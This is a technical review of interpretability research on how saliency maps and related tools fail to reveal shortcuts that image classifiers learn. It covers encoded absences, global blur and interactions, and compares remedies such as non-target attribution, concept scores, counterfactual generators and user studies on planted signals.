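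Dhurandhar and colleagues searched for additions to an image that would change its class. On a handwritten 3, they found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5. The absence of that line is part of the reason the image is a 3, and no ordinary saliency map can show it. The researchers report that the additions changed the class in 100% of cases, but the search keeps only additions that do so.

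The search can distinguish models that a flat map cannot. Suppose the models in the table answer "no stamp" when their output exceeds ½. Without its autoencoder term, the search changes the answer of the "no stamp anywhere" model by brightening one pixel to mid-grey. To change the answer of the average-darkness model, it has to turn the whole image mid-grey.

This method needs a pixel value that means "nothing here" so that it can recognise an addition. In the digit images, black is the background and any brighter pixel is ink. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested using the most common pixel value as "nothing" in colour images, but did not test this. Their other two datasets were not photographs. One consisted of invoices, each marked for the presence or absence of certain warning signs. For one invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties.

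Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* why treating brighter pixels as added content does not work for colour photographs, where the background can be any colour. If an object is darker than its background, brightening its pixels to match makes it disappear, but the method would count this as adding something. Their alternative adds named concepts, such as glasses on a face, and penalises any change that removes one. People must supply the list of concepts or another network must learn it, and this approach can identify a missing stamp only if stamps are on the list.

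Tabular data has the same problem in a milder form. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) defines adding a feature as moving its value away from a base value, which someone has to set for each column.

### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, avoid the need for an empty pixel value by defining absence through its effect on a neuron. Let $C$ be 1 if an image $x$ contains a certain concept and 0 if it does not, with everything else unchanged. The neuron $f_j$ encodes the absence of the concept in that image if

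$$f_j([x,\,C=1]) < f_j([x,\,C=0])$$

Adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. A concept is any family of patterns with the same effect on the neuron, such as pictures of dog snouts. The neuron can also be one of the network's outputs.

Under the definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a feature only if the feature suppresses it. A neuron unaffected by snouts and one suppressed by them can both output zero after a ReLU, but only the second encodes their absence. The definition sets no minimum size for the effect, so the red-minus-blue detector encodes the absence of blue, and so does a network whose output falls by a millionth when blue appears. To show that an absence matters, the analyst has to measure how far the activation falls when the feature is added. In photographs this measurement is only approximate, because pasting in a snout covers whatever was there before.

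Hesse and colleagues prove that networks can encode absences by constructing a neuron that does. It needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and some positive input that keeps the neuron active when the concept is absent. Let $a$ detect lung tissue, which every chest X-ray shows, and let $b$ detect the hospital stamp. The evidence for cancer is

$$z = a - 2b$$

On an image without a stamp, $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $z = 1$. With a zero baseline, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0. The scores would be the same if the weight on $b$ were 0, −200 or +5. A heatmap would show the lungs, which would reassure a radiologist. The weight on $b$ affects the scores only when the image has a stamp. Then $b = 1$, $z = -1$, and the scores for $a$ and $b$ are 1 and −2.

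The positive input can also come from a constant, as in $z = 1 - 2b$. When the image has no stamp, every score is 0 and the map is blank, as it is for the all-black image.

Even on a stamped image, the scores depend on which output is explained. If a ReLU follows $z$, the output for $a = b = 1$ is 0. Integrated Gradients gives both units a score of 0, because $a - 2b$ stays below zero all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley values are ½ for $a$ and −½ for $b$. An analyst who uses gradients should therefore explain the value before the ReLU.

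A network can also encode an absence without any negative weight. Hesse and colleagues point out that a concept can excite a neuron's competitors, which lowers the neuron's activation when the network normalises them all. For example, if the cancer score is always 0 and the healthy score is −2 without a stamp and 2 with one, the probability of cancer is 88.1% without a stamp and 11.9% with one. Because the raw cancer score never changes, a map of it shows nothing on any image, but a map of the probability can show the stamp as evidence against cancer.

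That map still needs an image with a stamp in it. Every stamped image comes from the general hospital, where most patients are healthy, so an analyst who looks only at images that the network labels as cancer will rarely see a stamp.

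## Planted absences and how to reveal them

An experimenter plants an absence by marking the images of one class but not the other. Many of the planted-signal tests described so far did this unintentionally, since a network that relies on a watermark for one class can rely on its absence for the other. Saliency maps of the unmarked images are hard to score because there is no mark for them to highlight.

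### Images with no correct region

Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in SMERF, their benchmark of white shapes on black. Under its simplest rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Six of the twelve combinations of objects lack that box, and for these the benchmark lists "none" under the objects that a correct map should highlight. Kim and colleagues did not compute the share of heat on relevant objects for such images, so the average for this rule covers only images for which the network outputs 1.

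Nine of the twelve combinations under the "both boxes" rule, and three of the ten under each of "Conditional 3" and "Conditional 4", have no score for relevant objects for the same reason. In total, 21 of the 72 labelled combinations lack this score.

SMERF can also overlook a relevant absence in an image that it does score. Under "Conditional 1", an image with the small box but no large box has the label 0, and adding the large box would change the label to 1. SMERF still counts the small box as the only relevant object, so a map with all its heat there scores 100%.

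Zhou and colleagues score heat against the joint effective region, the union of the areas that any of the planted signals could alter:

$$\phi_{\cup}(x) = \bigcup_{l} \phi_l(x)$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels that signal $l$ would change in image $x$. In an image without a watermark, the joint region is where the watermark could have been. Because the labels are random, an accurate network must use something inside this region, whether a mark or an empty space. Zhou and colleagues criticise two earlier benchmarks for scoring only the region of one class's own signal, because this can reject a correct map.

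Their appendix describes a related mistake. If a map highlights the whole background and leaves out the dog, a viewer may conclude that the network ignores the dog, even though the dog-shaped hole in the background still reveals that there is a dog.

The joint region is useful only if the signal can appear in a limited number of places. SMERF's boxes can appear almost anywhere, so their joint region would cover nearly the whole image and every map would score close to 100%, as with blur.

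### Present watermarks and missing ones

In the bird experiments, only the positive class had the artefact, and Zhou and colleagues scored the two classes separately. The maps often had a larger share of their heat in the watermark region when the watermark was there than when it was missing. The size of the gap is uncertain because the results are scatter plots with one point per class and network, and the paper gives no average for either class.

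They offer two explanations. One is that the network probably detects the watermark as if it were an object and predicts "negative" by default when it finds none. Suppose that the positive output is $4w - 2$, where $w$ is 1 if the network detects a watermark and 0 if not, and that the negative output is always 0. On a bare image the outputs are −2 and 0, so the network predicts "negative". The constant −2 determines this prediction, and no pixel contributes to that constant. In a real network, some faint heat from side effects would remain. Because the score divides by the total heat, however faint, it would mostly reflect where those side effects fall.

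The other explanation concerns methods such as LIME that hide parts of the image. Greying out a patch can remove a watermark but never add one. SHAP had an advantage because Zhou and colleagues gave it the entire test set as reference data. Half of those images had the artefact, so SHAP could compare an unmarked image with marked ones. This may partly explain why it did best overall.

Zhou and colleagues warn that saliency maps may mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction. In the X-ray example with the missing stamp, the map for "cancer" would be the misleading one.

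### A motion detector built by hand

Hesse and colleagues tested absences directly, starting with a network that copies a model of fly vision and whose every weight they set by hand. In the fruit fly, rightward motion excites certain neurons and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator appears larger as it nears, which creates motion in several directions at once, and the inhibition helps the fly distinguish this from simple rightward motion.

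The network receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer measures left-to-right motion, $L$, and right-to-left motion, $R$, and its two outputs combine them:

$$f_{\text{one-way}} = L - R \qquad\qquad f_{\text{both ways}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(L + R)$$

If each direction gives a signal of 1 when present, the two outputs are 1 and ½ for a clip with only left-to-right motion, and 0 and 1 for a clip with both directions, so the larger output is the right answer in both cases.

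Hesse and colleagues then used Integrated Gradients to explain the one-way output on the left-to-right clip. The map highlighted only the left-to-right motion. $R$ is zero on this clip, so its attribution is also zero, even though the two outputs would tie on the two-way clip without $R$'s negative weight. The patches that activated the one-way output most strongly also showed only left-to-right motion.

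### A network that looks for a green pixel

Next, Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. They generated 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 pixels in random mixtures of red and blue. Half of the images also had one green pixel. The network examines each pixel separately and averages the results over the image. Training did not always succeed, so they ran it five times and analysed the best network.

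The "no green" output had a positive weight on a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight on a channel that responds to green. The network had no constant terms, so other pixels had to keep this output positive when green was missing. Adding a green pixel to images without one lowered the output's average from 0.22 to −0.11.

Integrated Gradients explained the "no green" output by highlighting the red and blue pixels. These pixels are equally common in both classes, but a reader would conclude from the map that the network recognises the class by them. Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which looks for the smallest swap of patches between two images that changes the network's answer. It found the green pixel, but the result doesn't show whether the network relies on the pixel's presence, its absence or both.

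### Two ways to reveal an absence

Both remedies that Hesse and colleagues propose reuse existing tools. A standard attribution explains the class that the network predicts for an image. Non-target attribution explains a class on images of other classes, where the missing feature can appear. For the X-ray network that treats a missing stamp as evidence of cancer, an analyst would proceed as follows:

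1. Choose the output to explain, here "cancer".
2. Collect images of other classes, here X-rays of healthy patients. Many come from the general hospital and have its stamp.
3. Compute the attribution for "cancer" on each of them, although the network predicts "healthy", and keep the signs.
4. Look for regions with negative scores. In the earlier example with $z = a - 2b$, the lungs score 1 and the stamp −2.
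5. Add the highlighted feature to an image that lacks it, and check that the "cancer" output falls.

The other remedy works on a neuron instead of an image. Feature visualisation normally searches for the input that activates a neuron most, and such an input leaves out anything that suppresses the neuron. Hesse and colleagues search for the input that activates it least:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\, z_j(x)$$

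The value $z_j$ has to be taken before the ReLU, because strong and weak suppression look the same after it. The search can start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step, or it can go through patches from a dataset and keep those with the lowest values. The experiments mostly used patches. For the X-ray network, maximising $z_j$ would produce lungs without a stamp, and minimising it would produce the stamp.

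On the motion detector, non-target attribution gave right-to-left motion a negative score for the one-way output, and the least activating patch showed the same motion. For the output that averages both directions, the least activating patch had an activation of zero, so nothing in the data suppressed this output.

For an image with a green pixel, the map of the green-pixel network's "no green" output gave that pixel a negative score. The red and blue pixels also received negative scores for the "green" output, even though they carry no information about the class, because the second layer's weights were nearly mirror images. A feature with a negative score therefore lowers the output but does not necessarily distinguish the classes.

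Hesse and colleagues present the interpretation as their contribution and acknowledge that the algorithms are not new. Some adversarial attacks, which alter an image to fool a network, already use the gradient of a class that the image does not belong to.

### Suppressing patches in photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary classifiers encode absences, using three networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 validation images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. The table gives the average over all channels and images.

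| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

A random patch lowered the activation by about a tenth in the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, while the least activating patches lowered it by about 70% and 80%. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, both averages fell below zero. The summary unit of ViT-B/16, a transformer, hardly reacted to local patches, so Hesse and colleagues recorded its lowest activation at any position. The last row is therefore not comparable with the others. In ViT-B/16, too, the least activating patches lowered the value more than random ones, by 0.10 against 0.04.

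An older method describes neurons with logical expressions, some of which contain a NOT. Pasting in the concepts that followed the NOT had no more effect than pasting in random patches (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19, over the channels for which the method found a NOT). In that method, NOT means only that the neuron's active areas do not overlap with the concept, which can happen without the concept suppressing the neuron.

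Suppression was widespread. The least activating patches had a statistically different effect from random patches in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. These counts are high partly because the researchers chose the patches with the lowest responses in the whole validation set, and almost any channel with negative weights will have some patch that lowers its response.

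In a further test, Hesse and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified image, they took the channel that contributed most, found its eight least activating patches and pasted them along the border. This changed 84% of the predictions, against 8% for random patches. However, the patches also show parts of other objects, which the network may simply recognise. The researchers therefore repeated the test without letting any neuron's activation rise above its original value, and 8.2% of the predictions changed, against 3.5% for random patches.

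Most of the 84% therefore came from evidence for other classes. Suppression alone changed the prediction about 5 percentage points more often than the control did. Hesse and colleagues call this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches to suppress only one channel.

They also looked at which concepts suppress which channels. Channels that support one class often encoded the absence of a similar one. For instance, patches of a Leonberger, another dog breed, suppressed a channel that was important for "Border Collie". This is plausible, since the absence of a Leonberger's features helps separate the two breeds but would hardly help tell a dog from a car. But the evidence is a handful of examples, and for each one the researchers hand-picked three of the eight patches to make the concept clearer. The full sets were more mixed.

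### Coloured patches on skin lesions

Developers who know about a shortcut can penalise a network during training when its saliency map highlights that shortcut. In a public collection of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions and can become such a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues planted this signal by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and no malignant one. The training set had 1,168 images, half of them malignant.

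They compared two penalties. The usual one uses the attribution $A(x,t)$ for the correct class $t$ and penalises heat inside the patch. Their own also penalises the attribution for the other class, $t'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{BCE} + \lambda\left(\frac{|A(x,t)\,P(x)|}{|P(x)|} + \frac{|A(x,t')\,P(x)|}{|P(x)|}\right)$$

BCE is the ordinary classification loss, $P(x)$ marks the pixels of the patch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Only benign images have a patch, so wherever the penalty applies, $t$ is "benign" and $t'$ is "malignant". The usual penalty leaves out the second fraction and doubles the first. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over five training runs.

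| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Average of these two | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, no penalty | 4% | 99% | 51% | 0% |
| Patches, penalty on "benign" only | 66% | 88% | 77% | 17% |
| Patches, penalty on both outputs | 74% | 88% | 81% | 43% |
| No patches | 84% | 77% | 81% | not reported |

Without a penalty, the network learned almost nothing except the patch. With the usual penalty, it still relied on the patch, since its accuracy on malignant images dropped from 88% to 17% when the researchers added patches to them. The penalty had seemed to work because average accuracy on images without patches rose from 51% to 77%, and the share of attribution inside the patch fell from 40% to 8% on images like those in training.

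The predicted class depends only on which of the two outputs is larger. The penalty stopped the patch from raising the "benign" output, but the patch could still favor a "benign" prediction by lowering the "malignant" output. From the ordinary maps alone, the network would have looked repaired, but a non-target attribution showed strong negative heat on the patch for "malignant".

Penalising both outputs raised accuracy to 43% on malignant images with patches and to 81% on images without patches, the latter matching a network trained without patches. Adding a patch still cut accuracy on malignant images from 88% to 43%, so Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that their method removed the bias is too strong. Some of this drop may come from the disturbance that any unfamiliar patch causes. The corresponding figure for the network trained without patches would show how much, but it is missing.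 Penalising the difference between the two outputs would cover both routes with a single attribution, but the paper does not report testing this.

The results held in two variations. When only half of the training samples had the planted bias, average accuracy with the bias reversed (patches on malignant images only) was 41% without a penalty, 46% with the usual penalty and 64% with both. For a vision transformer, the figures were 16%, 56% and 60%, so penalising the second output added little.

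### What the remedies cost and miss

Penalising both outputs roughly doubled the computation needed for training in the two-class skin task. The computation grows with the number of classes, because the analyst has to explain each class on images of all the others. For ImageNet, that would mean up to 1,000 maps per image. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the patches that activate a channel least, then computing non-target attributions only for the images they came from. On ResNet-50, the ten images selected this way had an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for ten random images.

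The 112 for random images also shows that negative scores are noisy. In the skin experiment, malignant images without a patch already had an average negative attribution of 927, and adding the planted patch raised it to 1,469. In the green-pixel network, the same average rose from 0 to 10.4. An analyst therefore cannot treat every negative region in a real photograph as an encoded absence. Inserting the suspected concept and measuring the output is a more direct check.

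Non-target attribution requires images that contain the missing concept. If an auditor has X-rays only from the cancer centre, none of them contain the stamp, so no attribution can reveal it. A search for the least activating patch fails for the same reason. Minimisation that starts from noise could in principle produce an image of the stamp without an example, but the planted-signal experiments did not test this. The penalty requires even more, because someone has to mark the patch in every training image.

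In networks whose activation functions treat positive and negative values alike, a neuron can encode the presence of a feature with a negative value. The analyst would then have to interpret the results of both remedies in reverse.

### Silent features in language models and image generators

Attribution graphs trace how features inside a language model influence one another on a given prompt. The features often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a model's activations at one layer as a weighted sum of a few learned patterns. The standard graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, just as a heatmap does not show a missing stamp. If a model answers a question because a familiar name has switched off a feature that stands for "I don't know", the graph will not contain that feature.

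Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters when a researcher removes a feature and checks what changes at the next layer. Many sparse autoencoders score all features and keep only the $k$ highest. The ones for Pythia-70M, a small public language model, keep 16 of 32,768 at each position in the text.

For example, with $k = 2$ and feature scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, the third feature is silent. If removing a feature in the earlier layer lowers the second score to 2.7, the third feature replaces the second, and the true values become 5, 0 and 2.9. The standard graph keeps the original selection and predicts 5, 2.7 and 0.

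In five pairs of autoencoders for neighbouring layers, removing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change. Li's margin graph adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including those of silent features, and then selects again. On one pair from Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change.

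Li found that the standard graph more accurately predicted how removing a feature changes the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject, even though the other graph better predicted the features themselves. The entering and leaving features added up to a larger change than actually occurred inside the model.

Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the rule that keeps $k$ features. With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score instead, removing a feature still made some feature cross zero in 69% of cases, but those features accounted for only 5% of the change. A silent feature just below the cutoff is weak evidence that the language model itself encodes an absence.

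*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds similar graphs for image generators and explains a feature's value before the ReLU, which remains informative when the feature outputs zero. Suppose a feature has the value $h = 3a - 5b - 1$ before the ReLU, where $a$ and $b$ are earlier features. The feature outputs zero whenever $h$ is negative. If $a = b = 1$, then $h = -3$, and the contributions 3 and −5 show that $b$ suppressed the feature. If $a = b = 0$, then $h = -1$ comes from the constant alone, so no earlier feature suppressed it.

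The researcher has to choose which silent feature to explain, however. Silent features also never appear among the causes, because each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, so a silent feature contributes zero.

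## What people, concept scores and counterfactuals recover

Someone reading a saliency map also sees the image, the prediction and often other examples, and may infer from these what the map leaves out. Explanations that do not score pixels could in principle show a blur, a combination of features or a missing feature. Three user studies from 2020 to 2022 tested readers, and researchers have since tried newer tools on planted signals.

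### What readers notice in a heatmap

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants saw 12 similar photographs that the network had got right or wrong. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples.

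The heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions from 55.1% to 60.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Participants made correct predictions for 79% of the photographs that the network recognised correctly, but for fewer than half of those it got wrong.

Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. The researchers sorted the answers into features that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs and outline, and general attributes, such as colour, background and image quality. Features that a map can highlight made up 83.9% of the answers with heatmaps and 54.6% without. Colour and background made up a smaller share of the answers from participants who saw heatmaps.

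This is a change in shares, so it may only mean that the maps gave people more body parts to list. The study also had no planted signal, so the participants who left out colour may have been right to do so. The study shows that heatmaps steer attention towards features with a location, but it does not show that this made readers miss a real shortcut.

### Colour and shape on the same animal

Each of Sixt and colleagues' Two4Two images shows one of two abstract animals, Peeky or Stretchy, made of four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is shifted inwards in Peeky and outwards in Stretchy. The researchers can set the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), its posture and the background separately, so they know which features are related to the class.

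In the training images, red animals were more often Stretchies and blue ones more often Peekies when the legs were in an ambiguous position, so colour helped with the hardest cases. Block shape went with the class only when the legs already gave the answer. To measure what the trained network used, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and compared the outputs:

| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | How well the change in the attribute predicts the change in output (1 is perfectly) |
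|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Block shape and bending have similar flip rates, although bending had nothing to do with the class. The last column distinguishes them, because changes in bending moved the output in no consistent direction. The study therefore counted legs, colour and block shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

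Sixt and colleagues then recruited 240 people and kept 192 after excluding those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. Each person saw one of three displays:

- **Sorted examples:** 50 images in five columns, ordered by the network's output, with no further explanation.
- **Concepts:** patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's internal activations, shown as highlighted regions in example images.
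- **Counterfactuals:** rows of generated images in which an animal gradually changes until the network assigns it to the other class.

The counterfactuals were easy to produce because the network was invertible. The counterfactual for an image $x$ is $\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the network's internal description of $x$ and $w$ holds the weights of its final linear classifier. A larger $\alpha$ changes the output more. Participants judged whether each attribute was relevant, and the table shows the share who were right.

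| Display | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted examples | 86% | 59% | 93% | 96% | 70% | 81% |
| Concepts | 46% | 32% | 32% | 19% | 32% | 32% |
| Counterfactuals | 100% | 82% | 90% | 79% | 71% | 85% |

People had difficulty finding a colour bias from sorted examples. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) reports a pilot in which 43% of 30 people identified the bias this way. Many participants in the later study expected every image to fit the rule, so they concluded from a single blue Stretchy that colour was irrelevant.

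Participants who saw the concept display did worse than guessing. Its highlights often covered the entire animal, and one participant pointed out that this could mean colour, shape or rotation. Saliency maps have the same problem when features occupy the same region, but no group in this study saw ordinary saliency maps, so the evidence about them is indirect.

Counterfactuals helped most with colour, because participants could watch it change. They also misled some participants about the background, which shifted by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who noticed the background shift, 12 concluded that the background mattered. The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted examples could be due to chance.

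### Scores for named concepts

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) dates from 2018 and measures how a network responds to a concept that the analyst names. The analyst collects images with the concept, such as blurred scans, and images without it, and records the activations $a$ that both sets produce in one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and its weights give a direction $v$ that stands for the concept. For each image, the sensitivity of the class score $f$ to the concept is

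$$S = \nabla_a f(a)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has one unit for sharpness and one for the hospital stamp, and the cancer score is −2 times the sharpness. Blurring lowers only the sharpness unit, so the concept vector for blur is $v = (-1, 0)$. The gradient of the score is $(-2, 0)$, and its dot product with $v$ is $S = 2$, so blur counts as evidence for cancer anywhere in the image.

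Concept scores can also show an encoded absence. In the earlier network with output $z = a - 2b$, where $b$ detects the stamp, the sensitivity to the stamp is −2 even on an image without one. Input times gradient gave $b$ a score of zero on such an image.

Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV on the networks they had trained to rely on a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, they compared the planted signal with concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they tested for each signal by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur.

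If the planted signal was not among the concepts tested, the scores for the other concepts were similar in normal networks and networks that relied on the signal, so the analyst could not tell from them that a network relied on it. But TCAV seldom raised false alarms, whereas the saliency maps had highlighted tags that a network ignored.

Adebayo and colleagues do not explain why the blur failed. They used activations from every hidden layer, so a poor choice of layer is an unlikely cause. The direction $v$ itself may have been poor. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend a newer estimate because a classifier's weights can pick up noise. With $q = 1$ for images that contain the concept and $q = 0$ for the others, it is

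$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}$$

The 2022 result therefore applies to the older version of the method, and the newer one may do better on blur.

### Ranking the training images

Another method explains a prediction by listing the training images that influenced it most. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ counted slightly more in training:

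$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{T} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The calculation is unreliable for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a linear model they had trained to imitate each network.

This was the only method they tested that responded to all three signals. When a test image contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the network relied on that signal than if it did not. Because the method returns whole images, it can show a blurred background as easily as a tag.

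The analyst still has to pick a test image that contains the signal and then notice what the listed images have in common. One measure of ranking quality, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class, could also mislead. This share rose in the networks with the shortcut, so an analyst who relied on it would have trusted the defective networks more.

### Two hundred people and a dog-breed classifier

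Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use these methods. They showed networks that classified dog breeds to 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups that the network might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median ratings.

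| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Reliant network, uninformed | Reliant network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw concept scores gave the network that relied on the planted signal a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods led uninformed participants to clearly reject that network.

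The maps and concept scores did have some effect. In the uninformed group, the median rating with each was one point lower for the reliant network than for the normal one, while ratings based on predictions alone were the same for both. Ranked training images, which had responded to every planted signal in the numerical tests, made no difference to the median rating.

Adebayo and colleagues do not name the signal that participants saw, but it was probably the tag or the stripes, because the study's conclusions refer to visible signals. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether people can find a blur. Its medians on a five-point scale are also too coarse to rank the methods precisely.

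### Changing one property at a time

The edits that confirm reliance in a planted-signal test can also serve as an explanation. For an edit $g$, the quantity of interest is simply

$$\Delta = f(g(x)) - f(x)$$

This is one number for the whole edit, so the edit can alter every pixel, combine several marks or add something that was missing. In the X-ray example, three edits reveal the three shortcuts that a saliency map handles badly:

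| Shortcut for "cancer" | Edit | Result if the network relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner blur | Soften a sharp scan | The cancer score rises |
| Stamp and side marker together | Add the stamp, the marker, and then both | Only the pair raises the score |
| Missing stamp | Paste a stamp onto a bare scan | The cancer score falls |

Computing the interaction score requires the output with neither mark, with each mark alone, and with both. Removing marks one at a time misses an OR when both are present, because the remaining mark is enough to produce the same output. With 20 suspected properties, there are 190 pairs to test.

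Blurring a scan can also remove fine detail that may be evidence of disease, so the same edit should be tested on a network trained without the shortcut. The larger difficulty is that an analyst has to think of blur before testing for it. Counterfactual generators are meant to avoid this by searching for the edit automatically.

### Generating the change automatically

A counterfactual generator looks for a realistic image $\tilde{x}$, close to the original $x$, that the network classifies differently. If a positive output means the original class, the search is

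$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images, which a generative model usually supplies. In principle the result can show a change of colour or image quality as easily as a new object.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on a planted brightness signal. Their "Square" images show a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but in the training data the background's brightness was correlated with the square's, and the network learned to use the background.

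They compared three existing generators (ACE, DiME and FastDiME) with their own, SCE, which searches on a smoothed copy of the network. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with four random seeds and added an older generator, DAE, and a new one, DiDAE.

For each test, the table's "flipped" columns show how many images the generator moved to the other class. The 2026 rate is stricter because it excludes flips that do not carry over to a separately trained copy of the network. "Errors repaired" is the share of the network's errors on balanced test data that disappeared after retraining on the counterfactuals. A simulated expert judged which counterfactuals had changed only the background.

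| Generator | Flipped, 2025 | Errors repaired, 2025 | Flipped, 2026 (stricter) | Errors repaired, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3% | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| DiME | 32% | 9% | 8% | 69% |
| FastDiME | 24% | −3% | 7% | 66% |
| SCE | 100% | 93% | 92% | 91% |
| DAE | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| DiDAE | not tested | not tested | 82% | 77% |

Most generators usually failed to find the background change, although the network relied on nothing else. Bender and colleagues attribute this to flat regions and local minima in the network's output, where the search gets stuck. Their 2025 experiments support this explanation, since SCE without smoothing flipped only 2% of images. A missing or unconvincing counterfactual is therefore not evidence that a network ignores a property.

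The repair figures are less stable than the flip rates. DiME repaired 9% of the errors in the first test and 69% in the second. ACE's repair rate averaged 39% but varied between seeds by as much as that average. These figures depend on the retraining as well as on what the counterfactuals reveal.

Brightness in the Square images is also easier to isolate than a scanner's blur, because the background and the square occupy different pixels. Bender and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that SCE's methods for keeping edits simple and varied fail when one feature is global and overlaps another.

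The hospital shortcut on microscope slides is again the closest test to scanner blur. In the 2025 experiments, all malignant training samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. SCE flipped 53% of the images and repaired 22% of the errors, while the other generators repaired at most 16%.

### Edits along learned directions

DiDAE is meant for overlapping features. It encodes an image with a pretrained network, shifts the encoding along one direction from a list, and uses a generative model to turn the result back into an image. A direction isn't tied to a place in the image, so it can represent an object's colour separately from its shape.

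DiDAE needs a list of directions that includes the right one. For the Square images, the researchers used a describing network trained on the known properties, including background brightness. The 82% in the table is therefore evidence that DiDAE can display a global property someone has already supplied, but not that it can discover an unknown one.

For natural photographs, DiDAE searched an existing list of 6,144 directions, which an algorithm had learned without labels, for those that change a classifier's decision between freight cars and passenger cars. It counted a direction only if the edited image changed the real classifier's answer and a second check confirmed that the intended feature had changed. One of the top directions, which an automatic labelling tool had named "tracks", produced 40 flips that met both conditions.

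The before-and-after images showed that the name was inaccurate. The direction represented a central view down a receding track, which is a property of the whole composition. Retraining on these images raised average accuracy across the groups with and without this view from 96.4% to 97.2%. No one named the shortcut before the search began, but a person still had to interpret the images and decide that the view was a shortcut.

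### An agent that proposes the property

A language model can also suggest which property to change. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that forms a hypothesis about an image model, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises the hypothesis if the scores do not fit. They evaluated SAIA on 130 models with planted reliance on properties such as an object's colour or material, its background, or the age or gender of the person using it.

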